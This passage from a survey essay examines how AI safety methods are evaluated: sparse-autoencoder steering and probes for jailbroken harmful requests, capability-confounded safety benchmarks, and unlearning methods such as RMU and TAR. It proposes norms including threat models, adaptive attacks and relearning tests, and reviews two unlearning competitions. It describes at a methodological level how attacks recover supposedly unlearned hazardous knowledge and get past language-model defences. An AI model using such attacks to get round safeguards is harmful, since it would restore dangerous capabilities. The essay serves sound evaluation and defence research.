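In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on the problem with the labels. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several subjects, their sparse autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study. They write in the subtitle that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still worked best.

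The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too if they had rerun it. They also filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, whereas the original study started from a list of concepts and tested steering towards each one. Their result is good evidence that the original study underestimated the best features, but weaker evidence that a user who needs to steer towards a particular concept will find a feature for it.

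They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. But that training makes prompting the right baseline for someone who wants to control a chatbot. The objection has more force if the aim is to understand the model, since a prompt reveals nothing about its internals.

### Probing and harmful intent

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes. They collected 113 datasets and expected sparse autoencoders to help most under difficult conditions, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data.

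For most of the tests, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tunes five ordinary probing methods over ten settings each, picks the method that does best on validation data, and uses it on new test data. They then checked whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the choice improved the final result. Under normal conditions, the practitioner would have picked a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result became slightly worse. The extra probes also brought no overall improvement when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, validation scores would have been misleading, so the researchers compared single methods directly, and ordinary probes did at least as well as sparse-autoencoder probes.

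The practitioner chooses without seeing the test scores, so no sparse autoencoder could win just by being the luckiest of many. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025. They tested whether probes could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one sparse-autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on new ones. Training the sparse autoencoder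 further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team had released the sparse autoencoders that the other studies used, and after this and other disappointing results it made such research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues still found the technique useful for spotting accidental differences in formatting between their harmful and harmless examples. They removed these differences before the final comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe too. They mention that Kantamneni and colleagues had found such flaws with simpler methods.

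These two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. They also don't cover everything that sparse autoencoders might be good for, though Kantamneni and colleagues mention an earlier negative result in unlearning itself, where suppressing the relevant features removed bioweapon knowledge less effectively than the baselines did.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features, using artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction had been a standard sign of progress, much as a low score on the forget set has been in unlearning. In both cases, a method can score well without achieving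 what the score is supposed to measure.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A safety benchmark can also mislead by measuring a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models' scores on many safety benchmarks with their general ability. Many of the safety scores rise with both general ability and the computation used in training. A developer could then make a model larger and present the improvement in its safety score as safety research.

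If the correlation between a safety score and general ability were 0.9, differences in ability would account for 81% of the variation in the safety score. The benchmark could still be valid, because more capable models may really be safer in some respects. But to support a claim that a new method improves safety, a researcher would have to show that the score rises more than the model's general ability would predict. The paper proposes that safety research focus on goals that can be separated from general ability in this way.

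Unlearning has the reverse problem, because a badly damaged model looks safe. Most unlearning papers report general ability alongside forgetting. This is better than reporting a safety score alone, though a broad average can miss damage to subjects close to the one being unlearned.

### How unlearning compares

| Area | Is there an attacker? | Is success clearly defined? | Who re-tests? | Time until correction |
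|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defences | Yes, within a fixed limit | Yes | Mostly specialists in attacks | Months to about two years |
| Language-model defences | Yes, with almost no limit on prompts | Only for some tasks | Specialists in attacks, and the public | About 3 to 20 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | For practical tasks, but not for "true" features | Other researchers, and developers of the method | More than a year |
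| Safety benchmarks | No | Often disputed | Researchers who compare many benchmarks | Unknown |
| Unlearning | Yes, sometimes with the weights | For deleted records, but not for hazardous subjects | Specialists in attacks, and other unlearning researchers | About 4 to 6 months for TAR and RMU |

The table suggests that unlearning methods fail under attack at a typical rate, but unlearning combines an unusual number of problems. Like the defences, it faces an attacker, who may be able to change the model. It has often relied on weak baselines and on scores that don't measure the real goal, as has the work on sparse autoencoders. For hazardous knowledge, it also lacks the clear definition of success that makes attacks on image classifiers easy to check.

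Whether there is an attacker also affects how final a result is. Once an attack breaks a defence, that result stands, but a defence that survives one attack may fail against the next. Without an attacker, a method that loses to a baseline may still win after better tuning, as Jørgensen and Hansen partly showed for steering, and a fair comparison of two steering methods can settle which is better for a given task.

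Much of the re-testing depends on a few people. Carlini helped write all three re-tests of defences, as well as Qi and colleagues' study of TAR. Tramèr helped write two of the three and Łucki and colleagues' study of unlearning. Many contributors to the latest re-test work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A small group can't examine every new method, so less prominent ones may go untested for years. The group's members also tend to count a defence as failed if any attack within the stated limits succeeds. By contrast, some of the people who had invested most in sparse autoencoders published the negative results about them. Kantamneni and colleagues had found surprisingly few negative results before their own.

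Corrections to individual papers have often come quickly. RMU's designers published it in March 2024, and Łucki and colleagues published attacks on it that September. Research habits have changed more slowly. Adaptive attacks took about three years to become standard in papers on image defences, and even then most were too weak. Researchers working on language models then largely went back to fixed lists of known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defences worse than that of image defences a decade earlier.

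## Norms that would make method papers more trustworthy

Researchers who propose a method have practical reasons to test it lightly, because a serious attack takes time. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that, in the 2018 re-test of image defences, re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Attacks on language models can also be slow to run. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, the automated prompt search, normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or about 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. By contrast, a full evaluation on TOFU takes a few minutes. But time can't be the whole explanation, because a short relearning test is also quick, and many papers leave it out.

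Authors also test their own methods. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks, on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers. In all but one case, they found lower accuracy under attack than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points. Any weak attack makes a defence look better than it is, so these errors don't prove that the authors were biased, but they also don't cancel out across papers.

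Honest authors can produce a misleading literature just by publishing whatever passes their tests. As an invented example, suppose that 95 of every 100 ideas for a defence don't work, and that the authors' own attack exposes four fifths of those failures. The other 19 are published alongside the 5 that work, so 79% of the published defences don't work. It is plausible, but conjecture, that reviewers make this worse by preferring papers in which the new method wins.

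### A stated threat model

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise nobody can say what result would refute their claim. An unlearning paper might specify a user who can send 10,000 prompts, sees only the text of the replies and wants correct answers about virology. The abstract should then claim protection only against that kind of user.

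The abstract of the Harry Potter paper would have violated this norm, because it claimed effective erasure based on 300 prompts. The norm also protects authors. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack outside a defence's stated limits can be useful research but does not break the defence.

Stating a threat model takes a paragraph and may make the paper less appealing. The main objection to this norm is that authors can choose an attacker so weak that any method would pass. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. A clear threat model also doesn't make a claim true. TAR's designers set precise limits, and the released model failed within them.

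### Held-out questions

Authors should set aside some forget and retain questions, preferably in formats they did not use during development, and test on them only once, at the end. This would have revealed that the classifier in the early version of ECO relied on the word "college" in the benchmark's subject headings.

New questions are expensive when they require experts, and WMDP's questions cost roughly $50 each. Splitting an existing set costs almost nothing, but readers then have to trust that the authors looked at the held-out part only once. Unlearning methods also need the text they are supposed to remove, so nobody can keep a forget set secret from authors who run the method themselves.

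Held-out questions don't help much if they resemble the public ones. Models trained with RMU scored about the same on WMDP's 122 withheld questions as on the published ones, and attacks still recovered the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

### Equal tuning and repeated training

A fair comparison gives every method the same tuning budget and reports the whole trade-off between forgetting and usefulness. Five of the eight multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues checked would not have met this norm. For small models, this takes a few hours per method. Full trade-off curves take far longer, and those of Shkabrii and colleagues took about 2,000 processor hours, which many university groups can't afford.

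Equal tuning budgets are hard to define. In a grid search, 27 trials can test 27 values of one hyperparameter, but only three values each of three hyperparameters. Authors also tune their own method informally for months before the official search begins. A paper can at least report the total number of runs for each method, including those from development.

Repeating the whole experiment from several trained models would have shown how much SSD's results depend on the starting model. This takes little compute on TOFU but is infeasible for pretraining. Researchers should also repeat the attack, because the published attacks on TAR and RepNoise came from runs that happened to favour the defence.

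### Adaptive attacks by the authors

Carlini and colleagues want authors who have settled on a method to look for ways to defeat it. For unlearning, a sensible start is further training on harmless text, followed by attacks on whatever the method changes in the model.

Several of the checks in their paper carry over to relearning tests. One is to increase the attacker's budget until the attack succeeds. Any usable model can learn a subject from enough data, so if accuracy stays flat no matter how much target data the tester adds, the training has probably gone wrong. That check might have revealed the unstable early steps that made TAR look robust. Another check is to run the attack on a model built to be breakable, as Deeb and Roger did with hidden birthdays.

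Adaptive attacks mostly take skilled time. The strongest objection to requiring them is that nearly every image-defence paper that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested had included one, and the defences failed anyway. They suspect that part of the problem is how researchers publish attacks. Papers usually describe only the attack that worked, so the next team copies it without learning how anyone found it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote up their initial guesses and experiments for each defence as well as the final attack. If unlearning researchers listed the attacks they had tried and why they expected each to work, readers could judge how hard they had looked.

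### Injection limits and answer formats

Feng and colleagues propose that researchers who run recovery tests state an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information the attack may put into the model or prompt. They suggest measuring it by the number of bits available to the attacker, or by how much the attack's training data alone improves performance on the test. They admit that both measures are rough.

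Measuring what an attack teaches a comparison model would be a better norm than limiting the attack's size in bits. A strict limit would rule out the strongest attacks, and the optimized prompts showed that an attack can have room for all the answers without containing them. In Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning test, the comparison showed that hardly any of the RMU model's gain came from the training documents. This check requires one extra run, provided that a suitable comparison model exists.

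Feng and colleagues also want a table of results across answer formats, such as picking a letter, ranking the text of the options and writing a free answer. This would have shown that an RMU model near chance on multiple choice still answered one question in six when it had to write the answer. Free answers need a grader, which adds expense and errors. The table also has to include harmless questions, to catch models that write only gibberish.

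Their last proposal is to use memorisation tests only to detect failed unlearning. If a model can still reproduce a training text from a prompt much shorter than the text, unlearning has failed, but if it can't, that doesn't show unlearning has worked. These tests suit copyright claims better than claims about hazardous subjects, because knowledge of those subjects doesn't depend on exact wording.

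### Released checkpoints

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their source code and the exact model they tested, with a simple script that runs it. Without the original model, critics have to build their own version, and a bad result may come from their own mistakes. For instance, Che and colleagues trained their own TAR model, and it could barely write. Released code also let Lanyon and colleagues find the averaging error in SSD, and Qi and colleagues find the errors in RepNoise's evaluation.

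Releasing an unlearned model takes little effort and usually adds no risk, because most unlearning papers start from a model that anyone can already download. Release could be dangerous if the model contained information that no public model has. A company that tests unlearning on its own closed model can't publish the weights, but it can let selected outsiders attack the model.

Sharing code seems to have been the easiest norm to establish. Tramèr and colleagues found the code online or got it on request for all thirteen image defences in their 2020 study.

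### The first NeurIPS unlearning competition

When outsiders run the tests, a method's authors have no say in how it is evaluated. The largest such test in unlearning ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, in which a classifier had learned to guess people's ages from photographs and some of those people wanted their pictures deleted.

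The organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. For each deleted picture, they looked for the rule that best told the two groups apart by their confidence in the right answer. If the rule has a false-positive rate FPR and a false-negative rate FNR, then

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

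where $\delta$ is a small constant. A rule that does no better than guessing gives a value of about zero, and one that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction gives about 2.2. Every additional 0.5 halves the points for that picture, so a value of 2.2 earns a sixteenth of the points for a value near zero. The average over all deleted pictures is the forgetting score $F$, and the final score is

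$$F \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{retain accuracy, retrained}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}$$

Entrants submitted code and never saw the photographs or the models. The organisers kept the details of their attacks secret so that nobody could design a method around them. They used a new split of the data for the final ranking. An entry had to process all 512 models within eight hours.

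Afterwards the organisers compared seven of the top entries with published methods. Contrary to the practice in most method papers, they tuned most of the published methods, trying 27 combinations of settings for each. They chose the settings by the final score itself, averaged over ten repetitions, which would normally be cheating. They justified this on the grounds that entrants had spent months improving their methods against the same score, so weaker tuning could have exaggerated the progress. Several entries still won, which is much better evidence than beating untuned baselines.

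The advantage only partly carried over to a second dataset, which contained handwritten characters. With light tuning, only some entries beat the published methods, and the organisers found no good setting for one entry, Fanchuan, in the range they tried. They left out the fifth-placed entry because they couldn't reproduce it.

Such testing takes a lot of compute. The most rigorous version used 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that there is no reason to use an approximate method if checking it takes much more compute than retraining. Versions that used less compute mostly ranked the entries in the same order. The exception was the version used in the competition, which started every run from one trained model and underestimated Fanchuan, so there is a limit to how few trained models organisers can use.

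The competition tested methods for deleting records from an image classifier. It included no relearning test, so even a perfect score would not have supported a claim about what someone with the weights could recover.

### SemEval-2025 Task 4

SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, included one on unlearning in language models in 2025. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organisers had trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorise invented stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They ran each team's code on private forget and retain sets. If they had released those sets, a team could have trained a fresh model on the retain set alone and scored highly without unlearning anything.

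The final score averages three numbers: performance on the forget and retain tasks, a membership score and MMLU accuracy. The membership score is $1-2|A-0.5|$, where $A$ is the AUC of an attacker who tries to identify which texts were in the training data. It is highest when the attacker performs at chance. The table shows four results for the larger model, whose MMLU accuracy before unlearning was 0.494.

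| Team | Forget and retain tasks | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |

SHA256 would have won on average score alone, even though its model had lost most of its measurable general knowledge. Its MMLU accuracy of 0.275 was close to guessing. It did not win because the organisers excluded any model that kept less than 75% of its MMLU accuracy.

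ZJUKLAB's experience is a good argument for testing unlearning methods on private data. The team merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a nearly perfect membership score of 0.997 on the data the team had, but only 0.048 on the organisers' data. The team suggests that the datasets differed. Even so, a method paper based only on the team's own tests would have reported a final score of 0.806 instead of 0.487.

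The two papers also differ on what the low membership score means. The organisers take it as a sign that information remained in the model. But the score drops just as far when a model assigns the deleted texts a suspiciously low probability, as one of the two models ZJUKLAB merged did. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these explains the low score.

The team was unusually frank about its model's other faults. The model often answered questions with a string of sixes, even when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its score on 50 simple general-knowledge questions, phrased like those in the forget set, fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while its MMLU accuracy hardly changed. The contest's measure of usefulness did not detect this problem, but a check in a second answer format would have revealed it.

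SemEval did less well on other norms. The organisers ran each baseline at a single setting, which removed too much from the larger model and too little from the smaller one, so beating those baselines means little. No score tested the models after further training. Each team could also submit up to five versions and keep the best result, so luck could raise its score somewhat.

### Shared models and paid attackers

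A shared pool of models can keep growing after a competition ends. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image defences, offers more than 80 models for download. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers had been testing new attacks on the same two public models per dataset, and that some attacks may have become specialised to those two. With a pool, critics also don't have to re-implement each defence.

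An earlier site, RobustML, collected defences and relied on volunteers to attack them, but the volunteers did so too rarely and the site fell behind. A pool of unlearned models would therefore need someone to run a standard relearning test on every new model, with volunteers adding harder attacks.

Another option is to pay outsiders to attack a method. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies do this for their defences and give the attackers full details of how the defences work, though they acknowledge that large-scale human testing is expensive. If the payment is a prize for breaking a method, people will report the methods they break but not the ones they fail to break. A fixed fee, with the results published whatever the outcome, would avoid that bias but give the attacker less reason to persist.

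### Whether such norms changed practice

Research on image defences has had norms like these long enough for some effects to be visible. Tramèr and colleagues credit guidelines and other community efforts with the spread of adaptive attacks. A third of papers already included such attacks in 2018, so the 2019 paper with its checklist of common mistakes can't have started the trend. The published re-tests, which embarrassed many authors, probably mattered at least as much as the guidelines.

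Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. Carlini and colleagues, who wrote the guidelines, had warned of this, calling their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and telling readers not to follow it mindlessly.

AutoAttack dealt with the problem by leaving authors nothing to choose. It runs four different attacks in turn, each on the images where the earlier ones failed, and adjusts its step sizes automatically. RobustBench then applied it to more than 120 models, independently of their authors. For the top three entries in one published version of the leaderboard, the authors' figures were lower than AutoAttack's, by at most 0.06 points. So by 2021 the leading teams were testing their own models at least as harshly as AutoAttack did. In Croce and Hein's sample a year earlier, about a quarter of the models had scored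 more than ten points below their reported figures when tested with AutoAttack.

That success covers a narrow class of defences. RobustBench excludes classifiers that hide their gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each picture, because no standard attack works reliably on them. It also relies on an exact definition of success, and there is none for unlearning hazardous subjects. The habits did not carry over to research on language models.

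### Two objections

Developers soon start optimising for a fixed set of attacks. Even a contest as small as SemEval shows signs of this. Most entries ended above the MMLU threshold, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before their scores fell to it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that, at the leaderboard's usual perturbation limit, AutoAttack changes images so much that even simple methods can detect nearly all of them. A designer could exploit this with a detector that recognises AutoAttack's traces but misses subtler attacks.

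The designers of these tests largely agree with the objection. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on their leaderboard, and Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their automated attacks as a target for defences. A fixed suite is still useful as long as readers draw conclusions only from failures. Only methods that pass a standard relearning test need a more sophisticated one. Keeping some attacks secret, as the NeurIPS organisers did, keeps a suite useful for longer.

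The other objection is that demanding robustness against every attacker rules out methods that would stop casual misuse. The ZJUKLAB team argues that unlearning researchers should focus on what deletion policies need, rather than take on goals such as resistance to relearning. Filters, too, are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

This is a good argument against a single pass mark, but stating a threat model already addresses most of it. A method offered only as protection against casual users doesn't need to survive fine-tuning, though it does need to outperform filters and refusal training. The argument is also weaker for biological weapons than for personal data, because the people most likely to do serious harm with knowledge of such weapons would keep trying to get it.

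### RMU judged by these norms

The table applies the norms to the original RMU paper of March 2024, as Li and colleagues published it.

| Norm | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and matching claim | Mostly | They describe an attacker who sees only outputs, but also suggest a benefit for open models |
| Held-out questions | Partly | They withheld 122 biology questions, all in the public format |
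| Equal tuning | Partly | They tuned three baselines on the smallest model and skipped them on the larger two |
| Several trained models | In spirit | Nobody can repeat pretraining, but results were similar on three different models |
| Adaptive attacks | No | They ran an existing attack, unadapted, on two prompts |
| Injection control | No | They retrained on the forget set without a comparison model |
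| Several answer formats | No | The main results are all multiple choice |
| Released checkpoint | Yes | Two other groups later attacked the same downloadable model |

This is a better record than many later papers have. The missing injection control did little harm, because Li and colleagues concluded from that test that their method failed on open models, and a control could only have made that conclusion less negative. The missing adaptive attack mattered far more. The 2019 paper had already warned that existing attacks with default settings often fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength. Łucki and colleagues succeeded with an adapted version of the same attack within six months, partly because Li and colleagues had released the model.
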